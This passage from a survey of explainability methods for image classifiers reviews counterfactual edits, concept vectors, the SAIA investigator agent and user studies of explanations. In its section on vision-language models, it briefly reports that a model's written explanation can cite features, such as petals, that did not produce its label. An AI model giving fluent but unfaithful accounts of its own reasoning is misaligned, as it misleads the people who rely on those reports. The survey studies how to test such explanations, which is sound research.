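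CelebA contains many such correlations. *DoubleGen* (2025) compared CelebA's smiling and unsmiling faces and found attributes that are more common among the smiling ones. A generator trained only on the smiling faces produces these attributes too often, so its pictures don't show how everyone would look if they smiled.

It can be hard to tell whether a correlation comes from the generator or the detector. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) reports that when Jeanneret and colleagues' method changed faces from "young" to "old", it gave some women dark patches on the chin. The paper attributes the patches to the correlation between beards and age among men, and treats them as an error to remove. But if the detector had learned to associate a dark chin with "old", the patches would correctly explain its decision, and removing them would hide a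 flaw. Running the detector on a real photograph of a woman with her chin darkened would help show whether it had learned this association.

One control is to measure the attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. In the makeup example, a tester could run an age classifier on every edited face and count only those whose apparent age had not changed. None of the other 70 labels flipped, so the measured effect of makeup would disappear. This result depends on the accuracy of the age classifier. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) presents a method that reduces these side effects during the edit. In its tests on chest X-rays, a standard method that changed a medical finding also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex, while the new method largely suppressed those shifts.

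Planting a correlation in the detector gives a stronger test, because the researchers know the right answer. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes ten detectors for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Their training images linked effusion, to varying degrees, to the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers then generated versions of test images with only the view changed. The share of predictions that flipped rose from 11% with no planted link to 47% with the strongest. Ordinary accuracy measures on real images didn't reveal the problem. Some of the 11% may come from imperfect edits, so a similar rate in an unknown detector would be weak evidence that it relies on the view.

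### Realistic pictures that still mislead

An edited picture can look natural and differ visibly from the original, yet flip the label because of a quirk in the detector's response to that one image. Bender and colleagues point out that most methods limit their search to realistic pictures but don't guard against this. They train a smoother copy of the detector and use it to guide the search, which then follows broad trends in the score instead of small local bumps. They also argue that a crude picture that correctly shows what the detector uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't.

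*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) instead retrains the detector and counts how many of the edited pictures also flip the new detector's label. A flip that carries over is unlikely to be a quirk of one set of weights, but one that doesn't may still correctly explain the first detector, since retraining can produce a detector that relies on different attributes.

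## Answers in words: named attributes and automated investigators

An edited photograph shows what changed the label, but viewers have to put it into words themselves, and they sometimes choose different words for the same edit. A sentence such as "the detector depends on visible teeth" supplies the words, and a person can apply it to the next photograph without running a program. The difficulty is connecting the word to the detector. Some methods look inside the network for something that corresponds to the word, and others edit the named thing in the picture and record how the score changes.

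### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let users test any concept they could illustrate with pictures. "Striped" means whatever a folder of striped pictures has in common. To find out whether stripes matter to the label "zebra", the method works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. About 30 pictures of a concept were enough in some cases.
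2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces for each picture.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets of lists. Its weights, scaled to length 1, form the concept activation vector v. Moving a picture's activations along v makes them more like those of striped pictures.
4. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along v. This is the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v, where f(x) is the list of activations and h is the rest of the network, which turns that list into the score.
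5. Report the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer produces only two numbers and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient ∇h for one photograph is (2, 1), then S = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0, so making the activations more "striped" would raise the zebra score. For a photograph with gradient (1, −2), S = 0.6 − 1.6 = −1.0, so the same change would lower it. If S is positive for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the final score is 0.9. The final score depends only on the signs of S, so 90 tiny positive values give the same 0.9 as 90 large ones.

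Any folder of pictures yields a vector, even if the pictures are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. In one network this removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer. The concepts they kept included "red" for fire engines, "striped" for zebras, and "female" for aprons, although gender was not among the network's labels.

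To check the method against a known answer, the researchers wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. They trained four networks on sets with different shares of wrong captions, then tested them on pictures without captions, where a network that relied on captions would do badly. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognize cabs, but how much they relied on it for cucumbers varied with the share of wrong captions. The concept scores followed both patterns closely.

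The method needs the activations and gradients, so a customer who receives only scores can't use it. A positive S means that making the activations more "striped" would raise the score, but it doesn't show whether this zebra would have lost its label without its stripes.

### Which named concepts keep or change a label

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, address that second gap by erasing concepts from the activations. They take concept vectors from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, so they need no example pictures of each concept. The vector for "harbour" is CLIP's output for captions that mention a harbour. A linear map, learned from photographs, translates the classifier's activations into CLIP's representation, and another translates them back.

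With activations z and a single concept vector c of length 1, their own erasure method gives

r = z − (c · z) c

which removes the part of z that points along c. If c = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (3, 1), then c · z = 2.6 and r = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component left along c. The program translates the result back, runs the classifier's last layer on it and records whether the label has changed. The full formula also corrects for overlap when several concepts are involved.

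The researchers search for two kinds of set. An abductive explanation is a set of concepts that keeps the label when every other concept in the vocabulary is gone. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the label. Both must be minimal, meaning that no concept in the set is superfluous. For a face with a curved mouth and raised cheeks, the simple smile rules give:

| Rule | Abductive: enough to keep the label | Contrastive: removal changes the label |
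|---|---|---|
| "Mouth" | {mouth} | {mouth} |
| "Both" | {mouth, cheeks} | {mouth}; {cheeks} |
| "Either" | {mouth}; {cheeks} | {mouth, cheeks} |

A search over sets therefore also works for the "either" rule, which defeats a tester who changes one attribute at a time.

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets, too many to test one by one, so Canizales and colleagues shorten the search by assuming that restoring an erased concept never makes the classifier drop the label. They offer evidence that the assumption holds for their classifiers, but it would fail for a smile detector that counts tears as evidence against a smile.

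For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was enough to keep the label, and "forest" was enough for some photographs of deer. This suggests that the classifiers relied on the surroundings. For satellite pictures of lakes that one classifier had labelled "pasture", one search found an average of more than 10,000 abductive explanations per picture. But a few explanations recur across pictures, and for most of the groups tested, ten or fewer together covered every picture.

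### Fixing the names in advance

Another way to get names is to build them into the analysis. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, call their method language-anchored decomposition. A language model first lists 25 short phrases for each class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for cats. The program then draws a small red circle at each of about 49 positions on a photograph in turn, and uses CLIP to measure how well each marked copy matches each phrase. This produces a table S with a row for every position and a column for every phrase. The last step looks for a table W such that

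A ≈ S Wᵀ

where A holds the classifier's own activations at the same positions. Each column of W is the pattern of activations that goes with one phrase. Earlier methods let the computer choose both S and W, so they produced unnamed factors that a person had to label afterwards. "Factor 1" might mark the body of a guitar in one photograph and the fretboard in the next. Because S is fixed here, "maple neck" keeps its meaning from one photograph to another.

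To test the result, the researchers removed the top-ranked concepts from the reconstructed activations and measured how far the classifier's performance fell. They also added concepts back and measured how far performance recovered. A larger fall and a larger recovery are both better.

| Method, on 500 ImageNet categories | Adding concepts | Removing concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Language-anchored decomposition | 0.973 | 0.902 |
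| FACE, an earlier method with unnamed factors | 0.952 | 0.939 |
| Same activations, names left out | 0.942 | 0.507 |

Leaving out the names nearly halved the score for removal, so they evidently do more than label the factors. On photographs of diseased retinas, the method with named factors also did better at removal than the best method without them (0.954 versus 0.863). Akash and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease are in small areas that a phrase can pick out.

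The percentage that the method prints beside each phrase is the phrase's share of the reconstruction, not its effect on the label. A phrase like "crowd in the background" could account for a large share of the activations even if the last layer gave those activations almost no weight.

### Removing the named thing from the picture

An outsider can't erase anything from activations, but can erase things from the photograph. Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, combine existing models to do this using only the classifier's scores:

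1. A vision-language model, Gemma 3, lists concepts that it finds in the photograph, in any words.
2. SAM 3, a model that outlines whatever a phrase refers to, marks each concept's region. Concepts without a region drop out.
3. LaMa, a program for filling holes in pictures, removes one region at a time and paints in a plausible background.
4. The classifier scores each edited picture. The fall in the score for the original label is the concept's contribution.
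5. A database stores all the results by picture, concept and label. A language model queries it to write a summary for a whole class.

If a photograph scores 0.90 for "macaw" and 0.35 after the feathers are removed, "feathers" gets the difference, 0.55, for that photograph. The database can then give the average "feathers" score over all macaws.

Russo and colleagues compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, an earlier method that reads the network's internals. Both methods named regions in 15,380 pictures, and the same program removed them. The researchers then measured the percentage fall in the classifier's confidence. OCCAM found usable regions in 99.6% of pictures, and CE-FAM in 82.0%.

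| Classifier | Average fall, CE-FAM | Average fall, OCCAM | Largest fall, CE-FAM | Largest fall, OCCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 44 | 47 | 84 | 94 |
| ResNet18 | 49 | 52 | 88 | 96 |
| ViT-B/16 | 46 | 50 | 87 | 96 |

The researchers call the improvements moderate, which is fair, and matching a method that has access to the internals is an achievement. But these figures don't adjust for the size of the region, so a method that names larger things will remove more of the picture and lower the score further. In the example summary for macaws, the concepts with the largest effects included "parrot", "macaw" and "tropical bird", while "beak" and "eye" had very little effect. Removing a whole macaw naturally lowers the score for the label "macaw", so the explanation is about as informative as saying that a robin detector detects robins.

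In a further test, Russo and colleagues did correct for size. They ranked each model's concepts by influence, then removed the third, then the second as well, then all of the top three. The accuracy of one CLIP model fell from 0.69 to 0.23, 0.11 and 0.07. SigLIP, a similar model, kept a slightly larger share of its accuracy, falling from 0.78 to 0.29, 0.17 and 0.14. Removing random regions of the same size would help show how much of the fall is due to the chosen concepts.

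OCCAM's explanations are also more specific than its experiment can support. For the label "volleyball", it reported that two of the models were sensitive to smiling faces and that SigLIP relied on youth. But OCCAM tests an attribute by removing the region that SAM 3 marks for the word. For "youth", that region is presumably a young person, so everything else about the person is removed too. Removing a "smiling face" likewise removes the eyes, skin and hairline. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a region, as with a heatmap, and Gemma supplies the word for it. Testing "smiling" would require straightening the mouth and leaving the rest of the face unchanged.

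### An automated investigator

A person investigating a detector would look at its highest-scoring pictures, guess an attribute, make pictures to test the guess, and guess again if it failed. SAIA, the system described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, automates this loop. It is an agent, a language model that can run programs and use their results to decide what to do next. The researchers built it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave it a detector, the name of the detector's target, such as "teddy bear", and tools to:

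- score any picture with the detector
- fetch the ImageNet photographs with the highest scores
- generate pictures from a description
- edit a picture according to an instruction
- describe what several pictures have in common

SAIA lists several hypotheses and writes short programs to test them, for example by changing the colour of a suit and comparing the detector's scores. When the results converge on one attribute, it describes the detector's reliance on that attribute.

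SAIA then tests its hypothesis. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of pictures that should score high if the hypothesis is right, and ten of pictures that should score low. All twenty contain the target, but only the first ten contain the attribute. An image generator draws them and the detector scores them. If the average scores of the two groups are not far enough apart, SAIA receives the pictures and scores and starts another round. In one run, the first hypothesis was that a teddy-bear detector favoured educational settings. Some of the pictures contradicted this, and pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the next round tested whether the detector favoured those. Most runs stopped after two to four rounds. The limit is ten, which costs about $3.

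The self-test doesn't need a person to supply the correct answer. It checks whether the description predicts the detector's behaviour, which is Fong and Vedaldi's criterion for a faithful explanation.

### Detectors with planted reliances

To test whether SAIA's descriptions are right, the researchers built 130 detectors that rely on known attributes. Each combines two existing models, one that detects the object, such as a bird, and one that detects the planted attribute, such as a beach. The combined detector returns a low random score if there is no bird, the full score for a bird on a beach, and a reduced score for a bird anywhere else.

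The 130 detectors cover 18 kinds of reliance. Some rely on features of the object, such as its colour or material, others on its setting or state, such as a vase with flowers in it, and others on the age or gender of a person with the object. A last group reverses the usual association, as in a suit detector that scores higher when a woman wears the suit. This group tests whether the agent investigates or repeats stereotypes from its training.

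The size of the reduction depends on a number, α, which the paper defines inconsistently. In the method section, the program multiplies the score by α when the attribute is missing, but a higher α is also supposed to mean a stronger reliance. Multiplying by α = 0.9 would lower a score of 0.8 only to 0.72, which is a weak reliance, yet the researchers call 0.9 the harsh setting and 0.5 the softer one. They also found that accuracy collapses as α rises above 0.5. The program probably multiplies by 1 − α instead, which would lower 0.8 to 0.08 at the harsh setting and to 0.4 at the softer one. This reading is needed to make sense of the results, although the researchers describe α = 1 as no discount in one line of an appendix, which fits the stated rule.

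The main measure resembles the self-test. It is the share of twenty generated pictures for which the description correctly predicts a high or low score. SAIA had three competitors:

- a method that describes the detector's highest-scoring pictures and runs no experiments
- MAIA, an earlier agent that runs experiments but has no self-test, with the same tools and language model as SAIA
- ten separate runs of MAIA, from which the researchers kept the best description

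SAIA beat all three at both strengths of reliance, and its scores generally rose with each round towards those of the true descriptions. The third comparison matters most because MAIA also gets many attempts, so revising a failed hypothesis evidently helped more than starting again. SAIA did worse on the reversed associations than on the ordinary ones, though it still improved with more rounds. The researchers suspect that the language model's priors limit which hypotheses it tries.

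They also built ten detectors with two planted attributes each, such as wood and a beach for benches. Five required both attributes for a full score, and the other five required at least one.

| | Found neither | Found one | Found both |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" detectors, SAIA | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| "And" detectors, MAIA | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "Or" detectors, SAIA | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
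| "Or" detectors, MAIA | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The numbers are very small, but one would expect the gap between "and" and "or", given the trouble with the "either" rule. The researchers suggest that SAIA stops once it has found one attribute. That can explain only one of its four failures, because it found neither attribute in the other three. For the detector of benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA answered "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Such benches are often wooden, so this description would predict many scores correctly even though it names neither attribute.

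SAIA also depends on its image generator. When the researchers returned unrelated pictures for half of its requests, SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and either changed its approach or ignored those pictures. In another test, a tie detector relied on the wearer being a man. SAIA found this dependence regardless of how often the generator drew men, but needed more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. If every picture of a tie included a man, the pictures could not show whether the detector relied on the man as well as the tie.

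### Teachers, classrooms and crosswalks

The researchers then ran SAIA on two widely used models in which nobody had planted a reliance. They checked its descriptions on generated pictures and on real photographs with and without the named attribute. The table gives average scores, which use a different scale for each model.

| Model and target | Attribute that SAIA named | Generated, with / without | Real, with / without |
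|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | classroom | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | traditional laboratory | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | view from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | crosswalk | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.49 / 0.07 |

The researchers used a version of YOLOv8 for self-driving cars. A classroom is fair evidence that an adult in the picture is a teacher, and CLIP's gap on real photographs is small. The pedestrian result is more worrying because detecting people matters most where drivers don't expect them.

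The real photographs, however, are not matched pairs. Pedestrians away from crosswalks may have been further from the camera, partly hidden behind parked cars or photographed in poorer light, and any of these could lower the score. Adding a crosswalk under a pedestrian in the same photograph would isolate the crosswalk's effect. SAIA's editing tool can in principle make such pairs, so this limits the reported check rather than the approach. The agent also ran on a language model that newer ones have long since surpassed, so such a system could probably succeed more often now.

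### Explaining one detector with another

Most of the methods above explain a label using attributes that another program found, and that program's output also needs explaining. If the explanation is that the teeth are visible, someone can still ask why the program reported teeth. A concept activation vector is an attribute detector trained on a folder of examples. Akash and colleagues depend on CLIP to locate "pointy ears", Russo and colleagues depend on SAM 3 to outline a smiling face, and SAIA depends on how a generator depicts a classroom. In the test detectors, SigLIP's scores determine what counts as wood or a beach.

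In practice, a vector sometimes stands for something other than the word attached to it. When Kim and colleagues used a vector for "CEO" to sort pictures of stripes, the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because the vector encoded features of suits. Canizales and colleagues report that the most common explanations for one group of satellite pictures of farmland included "fairy" and "coal". One explanation for lakes that CLIP had misclassified as forest was "smoke, rat and duck". Absurd words like these warn the reader that something is wrong, but an equally wrong vector for a plausible word, such as "irrigation", would go unnoticed.

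The best reply is that a program used in an explanation has to be right, but nobody needs to know why. If a teeth detector agrees with people about which faces show teeth, then "the score falls when the teeth disappear" is true whatever the detector uses to find them. People can check that agreement by looking. In the same way, they can see whether the first ten of SAIA's twenty pictures show classrooms, so that experiment ultimately relies on human eyesight.

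The check has to use the pictures from the experiment, though. Suppose a teeth detector really responds to bright patches near the mouth. It might agree with people on 97% of ordinary photographs. A good experiment deliberately includes unusual cases, such as closed lips with pale lipstick, and the detector might be wrong on most of those. A person who looked through fifty of the experiment's pictures would find the fault in a few minutes.

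Looking at an image can settle whether it has an attribute only when people agree on what they see, so a term like "high cheekbones" would first have to be replaced by a measurement.

### Attributes without a word

A detector may use something that people have never named. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human word. Their examples come from board games. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that surprised experts, and the general idea behind the move, if there was one, is still unclear. Other researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters.

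Methods that answer in words will return a word even when none fits. If a smile detector responds to a particular pattern of shading on the cheeks, a method restricted to a vocabulary will return the nearest entry, perhaps "rosy cheeks". Hewitt and colleagues recommend coining new words for such concepts. Their example is a neuron in a language model that OpenAI's researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Because the name is familiar, people may assume that the neuron matches their own idea of sentiment, and a new name would remind them that it may not.

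One objection is that people already have all the words they need, since a long enough description can express anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible but argue that it would be unwieldy. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house in full every time and could not form "houseboat". For a single photograph, the objection seems right to me, because one long description or a few pairs of pictures takes little work.

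 For an engineer who meets the same pattern in hundreds of labels, a word would save a good deal of effort.

Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to Gemma, a language model, to show that a new word can express a machine's concept. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, until prompts containing it produced the kind of response that Gemma had rated highly. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 for responses prompted to be "extremely" the new word, and 3.2 for responses prompted to be the opposite. The word had therefore captured part of Gemma's standard, but a person still has to read the responses to work out what that standard is. The experiments all used language models, so the method is untested on image detectors.

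Pictures could teach people words for visual patterns that have no name. In the StylEx experiments, participants recognised the same unnamed change on different faces more than nine times out of ten. An engineer could show someone ten pairs of faces that differ in a shading pattern, call the pattern "blick", and test whether they can spot it in new photographs. This won't work for every pattern. Hewitt and colleagues note that a new word helps only if the learner can grasp the concept, and they don't expect that people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples.

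Akash and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much ordinary words miss. With 25 phrases per class, their method scored 0.902 when removing concepts, against 0.939 for FACE, which could use patterns that mean nothing to people. With 50 phrases, their method scored 0.953, so much of the shortfall seems to have come from using too few phrases rather than from a lack of suitable words. The comparison is uneven because FACE had only 25 factors and ImageNet's categories are things people already name and describe.

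### Fluent sentences

Vision-language models can label a picture and explain the label in the same reply. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) examined how good such explanations are. The researchers gave four models a few labelled pictures of, say, flower species, and asked them to classify a new one. The models had to reply in one of five formats: the label alone, a sentence of explanation, a list of visible features, "if … then" rules, or statements in a formal logic. In 2,080 runs, accuracy fell from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with formal logic.

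Most of that fall came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which dropped from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three averaged 93.3% with the label alone and 92.5% with formal logic. So the title's claim holds mainly for a small model and an unfamiliar format. Adding an explanation in an ordinary sentence barely lowered the scores.

More importantly, a correct label can come with a false explanation. In early trials, a model could identify a flower correctly but give the wrong number of petals, so the label can't have come from a correct count of the petals.

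An explanation can describe the picture accurately and still mislead about why the model chose its label. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues had another model grade the explanations on nine qualities, including whether they matched the picture and whether they cited features that separate the classes. Explanations that cited such features tended to accompany correct labels. But the grader was given only the picture and the reply, so it could not check whether those features had produced the label. A model might recognise a flower from its leaves and then write about its petals, because descriptions of flowers usually mention petals. The researchers cite Barez and others, who argue that a model's written reasoning may differ from its computation.

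An explanation in words is best treated as a hypothesis, however convincing it sounds. If a model's explanation is "because it has five petals", a tester can edit the image to add a sixth and see whether the label changes. The same test works on an explanation from SAIA, an engineer or the detector's manufacturer.

The sentence can pass such a test even if some of its words are wrong. A generator asked for a teacher in a classroom will probably also draw a blackboard, desks and children, and leave them out of a picture of a teacher in a park. If CLIP's score depends on the children, "classroom" will still predict it correctly on all twenty pictures. Finding out whether the score depends on the classroom or the children requires a picture of a teacher in a classroom without children, and another of a teacher with children in a park.

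Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a useless sentence will pass by chance. Suppose a tester accepts any sentence that correctly predicts at least 15 of 20 scores. A useless sentence, right half the time, would pass about 2% of the time. If the tester tries a new useless sentence in each of ten rounds, the chance that at least one passes is about 19%. The tester can then test the winning sentence once more, on twenty pictures not used to choose it. If that sentence is useless, it has only about a 2% chance of passing again.

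## Whether people can use the explanation

An explanation can be true of a detector and still be no help to the person who reads it. To find out whether an explanation is usable, experimenters have to give people something to do with it. For a smile detector, at least four tasks have answers that can be scored:

- predicting which label the detector will give a new photograph
- noticing that it relies on the wrong attribute, such as the cheeks
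- knowing when to distrust it, by picking out the labels that are wrong
- contesting a decision, for example by retaking a rejected passport photograph so that the detector accepts it

### Liking an explanation

Many studies ask for opinions instead. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026), a typical example, presents a method that explains an image's label with a few short phrases. Each of 39 volunteers saw ten images with their labels and explanations, and rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the explanations are visible features, that they faithfully describe the image, and that they have a clear causal relationship with the prediction.

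The first rating is useful because it penalises phrases like "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which one explanation in the sample questionnaire offered for a foxglove. The second compares the phrases with the picture, so it doesn't evaluate the model. Volunteers can't answer the third by looking, because they never saw what the model does when the feature changes. They could only judge whether the feature would be a plausible reason. The researchers also used only pictures that the model had labelled correctly, so the volunteers never had to spot an error.

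The new method got higher ratings than its rivals overall. For food, though, volunteers preferred a rival whose phrases came from a language model's general knowledge, without access to the training images. Those phrases may well have described food better, but the volunteers' preference is not evidence of how either classifier recognises food.

*DEXTER* (2025) had 100 Mechanical Turk workers judge how well its generated pictures matched what a classifier attends to. This study also didn't test whether people could predict what the classifier would do.

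People's opinions of an explanation can also differ from what they can do with it. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. On average, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after finishing a task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. They still preferred a model with explanations unless one without them was 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, depending on the stakes.

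Persuasive explanations are a more serious problem when the model is unfair. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), participants reviewed profiles of eight bar exam candidates, and some participants saw explanations padded with extras such as accuracy statistics. The paper's conclusion is that this padding led to unjustified support for highly discriminatory models. The study used profiles rather than photographs, but explanations of image classifiers could be padded in the same way.

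### Predicting the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested how well 1,150 people recruited on Mechanical Turk could predict a classifier's labels. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted its labels for seven new pictures. Some participants also saw a heatmap with each study picture. Nobody saw heatmaps while predicting, because a heatmap can give the label away without explaining anything, for instance if it is red for one class and blue for the other.

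The usefulness of a method is

utility = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

A control group saw heatmaps computed from the picture alone, without the classifier. This checks whether coloured pictures simply make people pay more attention.

The first classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third was a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the huskies and the foxes, half of the pictures shown had wrong labels, so knowing the animals didn't help. The table gives the percentage of labels that people predicted correctly, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks methods that reliably did better than showing no heatmap.

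| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8* | 60.0 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies) | 74.0* | 85.0* | 55.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4* | 58.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9* | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5* | 82.6 | 53.7 |

Grad-CAM's utility for huskies and wolves is 82.5 / 61.6 = 1.34, a large gain from fifteen study pictures. It did not help with the foxes. Its coarse blobs are probably good enough to show that a classifier relies on snow, but the leaves require attention to veins and edges, which may be why the finer gradient maps worked best for them.

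Colin and colleagues tested several possible reasons for the failure on foxes. The best predictor was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. That fits a limit of heatmaps, which show where in an image a model found evidence but not what the evidence was. But with only three sets of pictures, any other difference between the foxes and the remaining two sets could produce the same correlation.

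They also conclude that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their figures support this only weakly. The unrelated heatmaps lowered accuracy by three or four points on two of the three sets and raised it slightly on the third, the leaves.

Other forms of explanation have not clearly done better. Colin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with synthetic pictures, in which the researchers knew which attributes biased the model and asked people to find them. Neither named concepts nor counterfactual pictures helped people more than no explanation did.

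### Knowing when the label is wrong

Kim, Meister and colleagues tested heatmaps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a classifier that scores small patches of a picture separately and adds up the scores. They also tested two classifiers that explain a label by showing prototypes, small patches of training photographs that the model uses as typical examples of a class. Most of the pictures were of birds, which few participants could have identified unaided.

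In one task, participants saw a single label with its explanation and said whether the label seemed right. With Grad-CAM, they accepted 72% of the correct labels and 67% of the wrong ones. If correct and wrong labels were equally common, they would have been right about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. With a prototype method, the best of the four on this measure, they would have been right 60% of the time.

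In the harder task, participants saw a picture and four possible labels, each with its own explanation but with its name hidden. They picked the label they thought was correct and, separately, the one they thought the classifier had chosen. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Birds | Grad-CAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|
| Found the correct label, classifier right | 71% | 46% |
| Found the correct label, classifier wrong | 26% | 32% |
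| Found the classifier's choice, classifier right | 69% | 50% |
| Found the classifier's choice, classifier wrong | 54% | 30% |

When the classifier was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heatmaps could often tell which label it had chosen, but they did no better than chance at identifying the correct label. This is weaker evidence against the heatmaps than it seems, because a heatmap can correctly show what caused a label even when that cause doesn't justify it, and the viewer has to recognize that it doesn't. Anyone can see that a watermark is a bad reason for a label, but few people know warblers well enough to tell when the plumage is.

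Another approach is to describe a system's failures directly. In *Towards Transparent Systems*, Bansal, Farhadi and Parikh (2014) proposed that a vision system should come with a "specification sheet" listing the conditions in which it tends to fail, such as harsh lighting, a face turned away from the camera, or a young woman with a fringe. To make one, they collected pictures that a classifier had mislabelled, grouped them by shared attributes, and trained a simple classifier to separate each group from the correctly labelled pictures. As in Farhadi's earlier work on wheels, a penalty kept most weights at zero, so only a few attributes described each group.

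Mechanical Turk workers, who had no training in what the attributes meant, then judged whether pictures fitted the descriptions. The majority vote of ten workers was right for 85% of the celebrity faces and 74% of the animal pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. So lay people could follow the descriptions, at least when ten of them voted on each picture.

To foresee a failure from a sheet, a user has to follow it correctly, and the sheet has to be right about the system. Even for a user who never misjudged an attribute, an average of 55% of the faces a sheet flagged were real mistakes, compared with 45% for flagging at random. For animals, the figures were 71% and 61%. The classifiers were wrong about half the time, so there were plenty of failures to build the sheets from, but the sheets still captured only part of the pattern.

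The sheets come closest to helping someone contest or avoid a bad result. A person can retake a photograph with better lighting and face the camera. They can't change their age, but they at least learn from the age entry not to rely on the label.

### How many concepts people can handle

Some methods explain a label as a weighted sum of concepts. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows one for the label "bedroom" with 37 terms, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table, +1.3 for sky and −1.3 for a sofa. A room with a bed, a coffee table and a sofa gets 4.2 − 1.5 − 1.3 = 1.4 from these terms. A viewer who overlooks the coffee table gets 2.9 and may predict the wrong label. Every concept the viewer misses adds an error, even if the arithmetic is correct.

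In tests with 125 people on Mechanical Turk, participants recognised 72% of the concepts per image when the explanation had 8 concepts, missing roughly two, and 57% when it had 32, missing roughly fourteen. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and the researchers recommend this as an upper limit.

The limit seems too high, because even with only 8 concepts, people predicted the model's output correctly 65% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw example pictures instead. Individual scores varied so much, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, that the researchers see little or no advantage in the concepts. Explanations for the public should probably use well under 8 concepts.

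Bansal and colleagues' sheets for faces had about eleven groups of seven attributes, so a careful user might check 77 things before trusting one label. Arranging the groups as a tree cut this to about 40. One prototype classifier in *HIVE* had 511 decision points, with up to ten on the way to a label. Pilot participants found this overwhelming, so the researchers filled in most of the path and left people only the last two decisions.

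Colin and colleagues object to simplifying explanations for a test, because complexity is part of what makes explanations hard to use. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for also hiding the scores that such classifiers use, and for asking for fine-grained ratings that people give unreliably. If Colin and colleagues are right, the full explanations would be even less useful than the test results suggest. But the hidden scores might have helped people, so the full explanations could instead be more useful than the results suggest.

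### The semantic-pixel gap

Even a short list is useful only if the reader can find its items in the picture. People struggle to connect image pixels with objects, attributes and abstract concepts, a difficulty that Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025) call the "semantic-pixel gap" in *Interactivity x Explainability*. They drew the term from problems reported in earlier studies, including those on heatmaps and concept lists. This reverses the semantic gap, because the person now has to match a coloured patch in the computer's explanation to a word, or a word to a patch.

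They tried to narrow it by making explanations interactive. Twenty-four people, some experienced in machine learning or birdwatching and some in neither, spent about 90 minutes with mock-up explanations of bird identifications. Each explanation was a heatmap, a list of concepts or a set of prototypes, and came in four versions:

- a static picture
- a slider that hid the less important parts
- an overlay that named a part of the bird, or showed where it was, when the user pointed at it
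- menus for editing the bird, for example to give it a blue wing, that showed how the explanation and label changed

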